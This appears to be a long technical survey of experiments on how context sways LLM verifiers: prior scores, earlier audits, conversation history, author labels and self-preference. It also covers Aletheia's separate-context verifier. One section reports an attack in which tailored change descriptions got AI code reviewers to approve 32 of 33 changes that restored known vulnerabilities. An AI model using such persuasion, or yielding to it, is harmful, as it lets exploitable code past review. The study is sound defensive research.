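A verifier can start in a new session and still receive an earlier verdict. Many pipelines send work back for revision until it scores high enough, and some store the attempt number and the last score with each new version. If the program copies that record into the next request, the verifier gets the last score along with the work. Other pipelines check a long series of items in one conversation, so the verdicts on earlier items are still in context when the verifier checks the next one.

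### A low score for an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what such a record does to a score. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 produce one "competent but not exceptional" answer to each. Eight other models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the request contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In another, it also contained a note that the answer was a revision. In the last, it contained a block like this one:

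> Attempt metadata:
> - Attempt: 2 (This is a revision)
> - Prior score: 2.7

The program drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was always a failing score. The answers stayed the same throughout, so the score carried no information about them, but the request to the verifier did not include that fact.

Each model judged each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the output is). Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 gave a valid score. These are the average effects of the full block compared with no metadata:

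| Verifier | Change in score | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the shift in score lies below zero, though only just for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. The two increases in acceptance could easily be due to chance. The intervals are wider than the number of calls would suggest because they allow for the choice of the 20 texts. Claude's runs from −1.14 to −0.25, so the size of its shift probably depends a lot on what it is judging. Code review was the least affected category, with an average shift of −0.05 across the models, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for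 the other three.

Anchoring is the obvious explanation, but the main experiment can't separate it from a general increase in strictness. Every prior score was a fail and the answers were mostly decent, so either one would lower the verifier's scores. A test with high prior scores would have helped separate them. Comparing the effects of different prior scores could also help, since an anchored verifier should give lower scores after a 1.0 than after a 3.9.

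Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer, using the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit of the score. Without the block, the digit 5 had a probability of 93% and the digit 4 had 7%. With the block, the 4 had practically 100%, and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like pattern, because the verifier responds to the presence of a failing record and hardly at all to the number in it. The revision note by itself lowered the average score for this answer from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full block lowered it to 4.36. (The block also adds an attempt number, so the extra drop isn't necessarily due to the score.)

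The threshold pattern doesn't always hold, even for the same model. On one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, which is ordinary anchoring. Llama-3.2-3B showed the threshold pattern faintly on the creative-writing answer, and the two larger Llama models barely responded to the block.

A lower score after a failing record isn't necessarily a mistake. The anchors were uninformative by design, but a real prior score usually carries information about the work, so a verifier that takes the record at face value has some reason to be more careful. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention evidence that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. But the score belongs to the previous version, and the revision may have fixed whatever caused it. A verifier using the record sensibly would also respond more strongly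 to a 1.0 than to a 3.9, which GPT-4.1 didn't do on the creative-writing answer.

The researchers tried two remedies, again with GPT-4.1 and only on the one summary. In one prompt they told the verifier to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and in the other they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Prompt | Score without the block | Score with the block | Change | Effect of one more point in the prior score |
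|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step analysis made the shift larger and used 18% more tokens. The warning stopped the verifier from following the number, but the average score still fell by about as much as before.

That may slightly understate how much the warning helped. The warning raised the score even when there was no metadata to disregard, which makes the drop look bigger. If we take the standard prompt's score without the block (4.25) as the correct one, the verifier's score with the warning was 0.20 points too low instead of 0.43. In any case, one summary is too little evidence to rank the remedies, and leaving the block out avoids the problem entirely.

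### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The second test in the same paper used real data with human labels. A company's system sorts marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. Its original classifier, a small Llama model, labeled 219 of 441 messages correctly. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave the messages to GPT-4.1 for a second opinion, with and without a record of an earlier label.

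For the 222 errors, the record contained the classifier's own wrong label.

| What GPT-4.1 saw besides the message | Errors corrected | Same wrong label repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 (21.6%) | 146 (65.8%) |
| Revision note | 51 (23.0%) | 146 (65.8%) |
| Full record with the wrong label | 25 (11.3%) | 181 (81.5%) |

The record blocked 48% of the corrections, while the revision note alone did no harm. A bigger obstacle was that GPT-4.1 made the classifier's mistake on two-thirds of these messages without seeing any record (first row), so the check would have missed most of the errors even with a clean context.

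The researchers took the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and replaced each label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 got 167 right without the record. When the record was included, 17 of those 167 (10.18%) changed to the assigned wrong label, and overall accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. This is better evidence of anchoring than the numerical test, because the verdicts moved toward a specific label and not just downward.

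The warning worked much better here. With the warning, accuracy on these 219 messages was 74.4% both with and without the record, and only seven correct verdicts changed to the wrong label, compared with 20 under step-by-step analysis. On the 222 original errors, both prompts raised the correction rate, but the record still lowered it, from 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning and from 36.9% to 22.5% with the analysis. A developer who can't remove the record should test a warning on the actual task, because its effect on one summary is weak evidence of its effect on a classification.

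In both halves of this test the label shown was always wrong, whereas in the company's system it would have been right about half the time. A rough calculation suggests that showing labels in that system would hardly change accuracy, if correct labels are as persuasive as wrong ones. Without a record, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the classifier's wrong label on 76 messages, and showing the label reduced that number by a net 35, or 46%. At the same rate, correct labels would fix about 24 of the 52 mistakes that GPT-4.1 made on the other 219 messages, while wrong labels would lead to 23 fewer corrections.

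Showing GPT-4.1 the real label would still make its second opinion less useful, because it would agree with the classifier more often whether or not the classifier was right. If the company used disagreement to choose messages for human review, it would find fewer of the classifier's errors.

### A finished repair of a different item

An earlier verdict can also affect how a verifier judges unrelated work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The verifier's task was to detect whether a solution contained an error.

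The manipulation was an exchange about a different problem, placed before the request. In that exchange, the same model had audited a solution, been told "Now produce the corrected solution", and produced one. The request about the current item, including the problem, solution, instructions and output format, was byte-identical in every condition, so a change in how the developer asked for the check can't explain the result.

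It also can't come simply from a longer context. Mazaheri and Mazaheri compared the audit and repair with a filler exchange in which the model restated a maths problem in its own words without solving it. They matched each filler's length to that of the audit it replaced. The filler alone changed the false-alarm rate by +1.6, −0.2 and −0.3 points on the three models.

Compared with this filler, the audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three open models and five request wordings. The next table compares the audit and repair with an empty context, using the main wording, because the paper gives detection rates for that comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

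| Verifier | False alarms | Faulty solutions detected | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The models became more lenient. The criterion rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in d-prime was significant after correction. The experiment may have missed a small gain in discrimination, since d-prime is harder to measure and its estimated change was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations.

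Mazaheri and Mazaheri nevertheless call the shift beneficial for these verifiers, which had been too strict. One author read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged that 41 were wrong, eight were defensible under a stricter standard of proof, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the human labels. In one of the 41, the verifier wrote that a multiplication was correct but still flagged the step. The audit and repair reduced false alarms more than it reduced detections, so balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in six.

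Whether that remains true depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raises 3.5 fewer false alarms per 100 correct solutions but misses 1.6 more faults per 100 faulty ones. With equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, the trade stops being worthwhile once a missed fault is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. The break-even point is about five times as bad for Ministral and about nine times for Qwen3.6-27B.

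The benefit also disappeared when the two Qwen models could reason before answering. Their false-alarm rates without any earlier exchange were then only about 6%. The audit and repair still lowered these rates by roughly a fifth compared with the filler, but they were already so low that balanced accuracy didn't improve. This is probably the more relevant result, since most current pipelines presumably use a verifier that reasons.

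A developer can ask a verifier to be more lenient, but the effect is hard to predict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried a sentence saying that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized more for false reports than for misses. It lowered false alarms by 13.9 points on Ministral and 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B, at least as much as the audit and repair did. It had no clear effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, although the audit and repair did. They also told the verifier that it or another model would repair the solution later. On the Qwen models, every significant change in d-prime from these announcements was a decrease.

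### After an audit that found an error

If a model simply repeated its last verdict, an earlier "correct" would lead to another "correct", and that alone would explain the leniency. Most of the earlier audits by the two Qwen models had found nothing wrong, so there was nothing to repair. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore added a condition in which the earlier solution was faulty and the model was supposed to find and correct the error. A model that repeats its last verdict should report more errors in this condition.

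On Ministral, by contrast, false alarms fell by another 4.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the wording, and the difference was significant for all five wordings. In the ordinary audits, Ministral had often reported an error in a correct solution. Its false alarms fell by 10.3 points after an audit that reported an error, but didn't fall after one that reported none. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't assign the verdicts, but it agrees with the first.

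The other two models add little evidence. On Qwen3.6-27B, 37 of the 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring the solution correct, so the condition didn't work as intended. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a significant difference with only one of the five wordings.

The repair was only part of the cause. When the model restated its audit without repairing anything, false alarms were still lower than with the filler, significantly in 12 of the 15 combinations. Adding the repair lowered them further, significantly in 10 of the 15. How much each part mattered varied between models, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim to know the mechanism. A sound solution might look better next to a faulty one, or having just found an error might make a model less likely to flag the next solution.

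The direction of the effect also varies by model. On Gemma-4-31B, the audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. The researchers had excluded this model and another Gemma model before testing any hypothesis, because the two models' false-alarm rates didn't change even under explicit instructions to be strict or lenient.

### A conflict that may be a sign error

Mazaheri and Mazaheri present their result as contradicting *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of what it calls accumulated message effects. *AMEL* concludes in its abstract that verdicts drift toward the prevailing tone of the conversation, and that a negative history shifts them more than a positive one. If so, an audit that found an error should have made the verifier stricter.

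Temkit had twelve models answer yes or no to whether a piece of code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. The models judged 63 items, first without any history and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments in the same conversation. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were also accurate, so a mostly "no" history contained mostly bad code, comments or meals. The study used 84,088 calls.

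The effect of a history is a difference between two shares,

$$\text{bias score} = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{no history}),$$

where *r*\* is "no" for the mostly-"no" and balanced histories and "yes" for the mostly-"yes" ones. If verdicts followed the tone of the conversation, the score would be positive after a mostly-"no" history. It was negative:

| Earlier answers | Average bias score | Implied change in the share of "yes" |
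|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

By the paper's own formula, all three kinds of history made the models more approving, and a run of rejections had the largest effect. The overall average of −0.054, which Temkit describes as a drift toward "no", combines scores whose signs have opposite meanings. On a common scale, the average shift is about 9 points toward "yes".

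Other results in the paper support its formula over its headline claim. In a code-review test, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a 13% probability without a history and a higher probability after either a mostly-"no" or a mostly-"yes" history. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern. An appendix lists five forum comments, including a customer's complaint that a product was a waste of money. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each one in all ten tries without a history and accepted each one in all ten tries after a mostly-"no" history. The project's interpretation has also changed. Its code page, chutapp's *AMEL*, describes a shift toward the conversation's tone regardless of the right answer, while the later paper says that models resist that tone when it conflicts with the item.

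Temkit has published the raw responses, so a recount could settle whether the formula or the headline is right. If the formula is right, the two studies agree that earlier verdicts made most verifiers more lenient, and that earlier rejections did so more than earlier approvals. If the headline is right, the studies conflict, possibly because their tasks differ. Judging whether code is ready for production leaves far more room for opinion than checking a maths solution for wrong steps.

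The two studies also agree on the effect of filler. For two models on the code-review items, Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgments with 50 trivia questions and answers. By the formula, the share of "no" answers then fell by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 30 and 45 after a balanced history of judgments. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judgments rather than from the presence of a prior conversation.

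A balanced history had nearly the same effect as a mostly negative one, so looking better next to bad work is probably not the whole explanation. The model may also use the examples to judge how strict to be. GPT-4.1 Nano approved hardly any code when given only the question, and a few approved examples may have corrected that. Results for the clearly bad items hardly changed on average, which fits either explanation, though a model may just be hard to sway when it is certain about an item.

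Some of Temkit's findings don't depend on the sign. The majority verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% in code review and 6% for meals. Verdicts shifted more on items where the model had been inconsistent without a history. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty, and in two models the position of the five one-sided judgments in a 50-turn conversation made no difference.

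### One context per item or one for the batch

Suppose a developer has 40 patches to review. If all 40 go through one conversation, the patch that drops indebted customers from the export might pass after a run of terrible patches but fail if it comes first. If each patch gets a new call, the order can't matter. A pipeline can use a new call for each patch without hiding the generator's conversation, or the reverse. For example, a reviewer that never sees how the generator worked can still have 39 of its own reviews in context.

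Restarting the conversation every 20 patches wouldn't help much. One earlier audit was enough to shift the verdicts in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, and five judgments were enough in Temkit's, so most patches in each group of 20 would still be affected.

Temkit recommends a fresh context wherever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, and otherwise shuffled batches with a balance of good and bad items. The evidence for balancing is weak, because the half-and-half histories shifted the verdicts almost as much as the mostly-"no" ones did. In a separate test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their earlier answers left in context. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% when the items ran from good to bad, and showed no trend when good and bad alternated. But the later items in the sorted batch were worse, as Temkit acknowledges, so a verifier with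 no memory would have produced a similar rise. Shuffling is still sensible because it keeps earlier items from always influencing the same kind of work.

Temkit warns that fresh contexts cost more, but they also avoid resending earlier patches. When 40 reviews share one conversation, the program sends the first patch 40 times, once for its own review and once with each later review. Which arrangement is cheaper depends on the length of the patches and the provider's discount for repeated text.

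Earlier items can also be useful, because they show the verifier what standard to apply. A developer can keep that benefit and give every patch the same context by putting the same few judged examples before each one. But the examples can affect the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found while evaluating a financial assistant that adding one scored example changed the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments with five models, adding a reference answer marked with the top score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores. Listing the score descriptions in reverse order changed 22% to 46% on the same data, so much of this effect may be general sensitivity to the prompt. Some of the changes may also have been improvements. It would be safest to choose the examples once, test the verifier with them on work of known quality, and then keep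 them fixed.

In a revision loop, the earlier verdict is about the same work, so discarding all of it loses useful information. If the first review of the export patch found that it drops customers who still owe money, the second reviewer should probably check whether the new version does too. The developer can pass on that fault as something to test and leave out the score of 2 out of 5. The reviewer can verify the fault against the new version, but can only follow or ignore the score. None of these experiments compares passing on findings with passing on scores. The second same-session review in Song's experiment received the first one's findings, but it differed from the other reviews in too many ways to settle the question.

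## Hiding who wrote the work and how its author describes it

Many scientific journals use blind review, in which reviewers read a paper without knowing who wrote it. A pipeline can similarly give the verifier the draft without the author's name or the author's description of it, so that the verifier judges the work rather than the author's reputation or assurances. Chain-of-Verification uses a different remedy, which is to hide the draft itself.

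### Unlabelled answers in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several model calls answer the same question, then answer again after receiving one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested the effect of hiding which answer came from which call. Five copies of a model debated, and each received its own previous answer and that of one peer. The standard prompt introduced the model's own answer as "your most recent opinion" and the peer's as another agent's. The anonymised prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order.

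Choi and colleagues looked at the cases in which the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The gap Δ is conformity minus obstinacy. In their mathematical model, an agent starts with some weight α on each possible answer and adds a further weight *w* for each opinion it reads, which gives

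$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer's answer}} - \alpha_{\text{own answer}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total weight}}.$$

The first bracket is the difference in what the agent already believed, and the second is the effect of knowing who wrote each answer. Anonymising the answers should reduce the second to zero.

When labels showed who wrote each answer, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. This test used 272 medical questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Without the labels, the shares were 51% and 49%, a gap of 2.4 points. The labels made agents favor their peers' answers more in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so excessive deference was much more common than stubbornness.

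The small gap in the anonymised debate is weak evidence that the model judges well. When both answers come from copies of the same model and nothing marks which is whose, an agent that wrote A and reads B gets the same prompt as one that wrote B and reads A, so the two shares should be about equal however well or badly the model judges. The 0.608 is the informative figure, although the standard prompt also always put the agent's own answer first, so order may have contributed to it.

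Anonymising the answers changed which mistakes the agents made. On the same medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of abandoning a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64%, while its rate of adopting a peer's right answer fell by only 15%. But debate accuracy stayed largely the same across the benchmarks. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected, because removing names gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

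Names could be useful evidence if some agents were experts. The researchers gave agents different roles and found that anonymising them reduced conformity by about a third in both cases, from 52% to 35% towards a "Doctor" and from 64% to 43% towards a general "Assistant". But both roles scored about 80% when answering alone, so anonymising them hid no real difference in expertise.

### One statement, nine possible authors

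A source label can affect a judgment much more when the verifier associates the source with a particular opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and health topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, once without a source and once under each of nine labels. The labels attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the USA, a language model, or one of the four models by name.

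When the statements were shown without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of writer and judge. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered average agreement for all four models. It fell most for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points over all topics and 24 points on international politics. On international politics, it fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 5 for the other two models. The label "LLM" changed average agreement by less than one point.

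In one example, Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The second score seems to reflect whether the statement suited the supposed author rather than whether it was reasonable. Similarly, Grok 2's score for a statement about universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American.

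The experiment shows that a label can change how a verifier interprets what it is judging. It doesn't show whether labels make a verifier miss more errors, because these ratings measure agreement with opinions, which have no answer key. A developer has little reason to include the author's nationality or employer if the verifier doesn't need it.

### Recognising one's own work

Removing the author's name leaves the author's style in the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. If recognition causes the preference, a verifier can favour its own work even in a blind review.

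Later studies suggest that much of this apparent self-preference has other causes. A judge may be right to prefer its own answers if they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. But they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong, particularly on maths problems and MMLU.

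The second result matters more for a verifier, since its job is to catch wrong answers. But the result may come from the model's false beliefs rather than from recognising its own style, and disguising the author wouldn't change those beliefs.

Another explanation is that judges are often uncertain on hard questions, and an uncertain judge will sometimes choose its own answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this with a baseline from models of similar ability. The correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on the MATH500 maths problems, but on MMLU seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

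Chae and colleagues removed writing style as a clue to authorship by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a set of 200 describing story elements. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Given only the chosen sentences, a simple classifier still identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Rewriting a text in a neutral style would therefore leave some clues to who wrote it.

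The judges did not seem to act on these clues. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, self-preference averaged 0.003 points among the eight judges that made real use of the scale. But an average near zero can hide preferences in both directions, and a further analysis found considerable variation between judges.

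### When the label says "your own"

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. They paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally in the blind test. The judge then rated each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

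Judges scored work 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Compared with their blind scores, six of the ten judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

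This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that stating who wrote an insecure patch hardly changed its risk rating, while placing the patch in the model's own turn changed it more. The table lists the other experiments in which a model was told which work was its own.

| Experiment | What the model does | Effect of the "own" label |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, main test | Rates story elements from 1 to 7 | 0.43 higher than with "another language model" |
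| Chae and colleagues, second test | Rates research proposals from 1 to 10 | 0.20 higher overall, 0.12 lower for feasibility |
| Khullar and colleagues | Rates the risk of insecure patches from 0 to 10 | Averages under different labels usually within 0.5 |
| Guey and Bougault, first pilot | Accepts or rejects edits to a draft | 44.3% accepted, compared with 43.5% for another model's draft |
| Germani and Spitale | Rates agreement with opinions | Lower than with no label for three of four models |
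| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Chooses an answer after a disagreement | Kept its own answer in 19% of cases, compared with 49% without labels |

The findings conflict partly because the two teams judge their shifts by different standards, and the same small shift could be called both a bias and weak. A shift of 0.43 covers about 7% of a seven-point scale, and 0.5 covers 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues call their shift a bias because it is statistically clear over 4,800 ratings. Khullar and colleagues call theirs weak because moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much larger effect.

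The tasks also differ in how much they depend on judgment. Whether a set of story elements is original is a matter of opinion, so a label can easily influence the score. An insecure patch contains a specific flaw, and a verifier that has found it is less likely to be influenced by who wrote the patch. The research proposals fit this pattern only partly. Their labels had a smaller effect, about 2% of the scale, but predicting whether a research idea will work also takes a lot of judgment.

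Choi and colleagues asked agents to consider the opinions and give "an updated response", which an agent may read as a hint to change its mind. A judge that only has to give a score gets no such hint. This difference in the request could explain why the label helped a model's own work in one experiment and hurt it in the other, but neither experiment tested this.

Several differences remain unexplained. The "own" label raised scores for the novelty of research proposals but lowered them for feasibility, although the judges and the wording were the same. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, the label lowered agreement with most opinions, but Mistral agreed more with statements about the origin of COVID-19 when they were labeled as its own. The experiments also used different models, so explaining these differences would require testing one set of judges with one pair of labels, on tasks with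 and without an answer key.

None of these tests shows whether the "own" label makes a verifier worse at telling good work from bad. If every item has the same label and all the scores rise equally, only the verifier's strictness changes. Labels are a bigger risk when a verifier compares its own work with another model's. Chae and colleagues matched pairs to within 0.25 points, so a 0.43-point shift is large enough to reverse their order.

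### Descriptions that vouch for a change

A developer who proposes a change to a shared project usually submits it with a description of what it does and why it is safe. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, studied whether such assurances affect automated security reviews. In their first test, six models examined 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired versions, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt asserting that the file did not have that kind of vulnerability. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

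| Reviewer | Vulnerable files flagged | Repaired files flagged | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.1 → 0.3 | −1.9 → 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.2 → 0.1 | −1.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.2 → 0.6 | −1.8 → −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.5 → 0.7 | −1.4 → −0.9 |

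Detection fell for all four, but false alarms fell with it. The assurance made the reviewers more lenient and not clearly worse at telling vulnerable files from repaired ones, which they had hardly been able to do in the first place. (About a quarter of the flags on repaired files that the researchers checked by hand pointed to other real bugs, so the false-alarm rates are somewhat too high.)

The drop in detection also overstates how much the assurance hurt the two Claude models' ability to find real flaws. The researchers checked whether each flag on a vulnerable file named the actual vulnerability. Multiplying the share of flags that did by the detection rate suggests that Opus found the real flaw in about 52% of the files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the assurance, and Sonnet in 41% and 44%. The flags these two models dropped had mostly named the wrong problem. GPT-4o mini named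 the real flaw in only 3% of the files after the assurance.

The second experiment put the claims in the change descriptions, where an author would make them. Alexopoulos and colleagues submitted 33 changes, each restoring a known vulnerability to a copy of a real project, for review by either Claude Code or CodeRabbit. The tools rejected 29 of them when the descriptions were bare. Stock claims of expertise or correctness barely helped and sometimes made the reviewer suspicious. But descriptions written to answer the particular reviewer's objections eventually got 32 of the 33 approved.

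Removing the description led the tools to reject 16 of those 32 changes. Removing the author's commit messages (short notes saved with each change) and code comments as well led them to reject 12 more. They had already approved the other four with the bare description, so withholding the author's whole account restored every detection that the account had prevented.

The evidence for removing only the description is weaker, because approvals varied when the same reviews were repeated. When the researchers repeated the reviews without removing anything, Claude Code withheld approval 24% of the time and CodeRabbit 34%. Without the description, they withheld it 76% and 40% of the time. CodeRabbit's small increase could easily be chance, and its reviews seem to have depended more on the commit messages and comments.

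Comments are also part of the code, so hiding them from a reviewer slightly changes the work it judges. Every change in this experiment was harmful, so the experiment could not measure how many sound changes the reviewers would reject without a description.

### What the verifier loses without the description

An author's description can contain both assurances and information about intent. If there is an original request, as with the export patch, a developer can pass on the request and withhold the description. But a stranger's change to an open-source project may come with no request, and the author's description may be the only statement of what the change should do.

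Hiding the author's description probably matters less in a security review than in a general code review. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) notes that general code reviewers usually check whether a change behaves as intended, while security reviewers must also check whether it leaves a way to attack the system. A reviewer can often recognise a security hole without knowing why the author made the change.

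Even a false description can help a reviewer catch a harmful change. Claude Code approved one of the harmful changes when it came with the bare description, but rejected it when the description said it added a protection. It compared the claim with the code and saw that the code removed that protection.

A developer could get some of both benefits by using two calls. The first would review the code with the request but without the author's description, so it would have no assurances to rely on. The second would compare the description with the code and could still catch a false assurance. Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and none of the experiments discussed here measure how many faults a reviewer misses because it lacks an honest description.

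## Separate verifiers in proof-writing and long-task agent systems

Some of the strongest systems for writing proofs and doing long office tasks check their work in a separate context. Their builders mostly report the whole system's performance and rarely test the effect of separating the contexts on its own, so a high score is weak evidence of how much the separation contributed.

### Aletheia: checking the solution without the thinking

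Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, has three parts that all run on the same Gemini base model. The Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, the Verifier judges it, and the Reviser changes it. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, say they chose this design after observing that separating a model's final output from its thinking (the reasoning it writes before the output), combined with well-chosen prompts, let the model recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. This implies that the Verifier reads the written solution but not the thinking behind it.

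They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long train of thought may act as misleading support for a wrong solution. If the thinking misleads the model, hiding it should help even with the same prompt. If the model is bluffing, a prompt to look for faults might work with the thinking still in view. Aletheia changes both the context and the prompt, and Feng and colleagues report no version that changes only one.

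Aletheia was compared with Gemini Deep Think, an agent that explores several ideas in parallel, on the same base model. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, Aletheia scored 93% and beat Deep Think at every amount of compute tested. Deep Think also attempted 13 problems that Aletheia had already solved, taken from an online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved eight, using about twice as much compute per problem. This second comparison favours Aletheia because the list excludes any problem that only Deep Think could solve. The two agents differ in their whole procedure, so neither comparison shows how much the Verifier's separate context adds.

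Aletheia often gives no answer because it has a Verifier. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in exchange for more reliable ones, since checking them takes experts' time.

### What the Verifier let through

An earlier version of Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that the database listed as open, and returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

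Even a fairly good verifier can produce a list like this when correct solutions are rare. If Aletheia had no correct solution to any of the 488 problems for which it returned nothing, it would have withheld 488 of 625 wrong solutions, or 78%, and most of what it returned would still be wrong.

A cycle that stops at the first approval also gives the generator many chances to get a flawed proof accepted, even if each check starts in a fresh context. If a verifier misses 10% of flawed proofs and the generator submits ten of them in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the misses are independent.

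The other 50 technically correct solutions answered a different question from the one Erdős intended, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues say the model tends to interpret ambiguous questions in the way that is easiest to answer. A verifier built on the same model may well do the same, even if it has not seen the generator's thinking.

With newer base models, Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions were not yet online. Two runs each returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted rated at least one solution to each of the six as correct. Across both runs, 9 of the 12 solutions were correct, so Aletheia still approved three incorrect ones.

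### DeepSeekMath-V2: a generator that overrates its proofs

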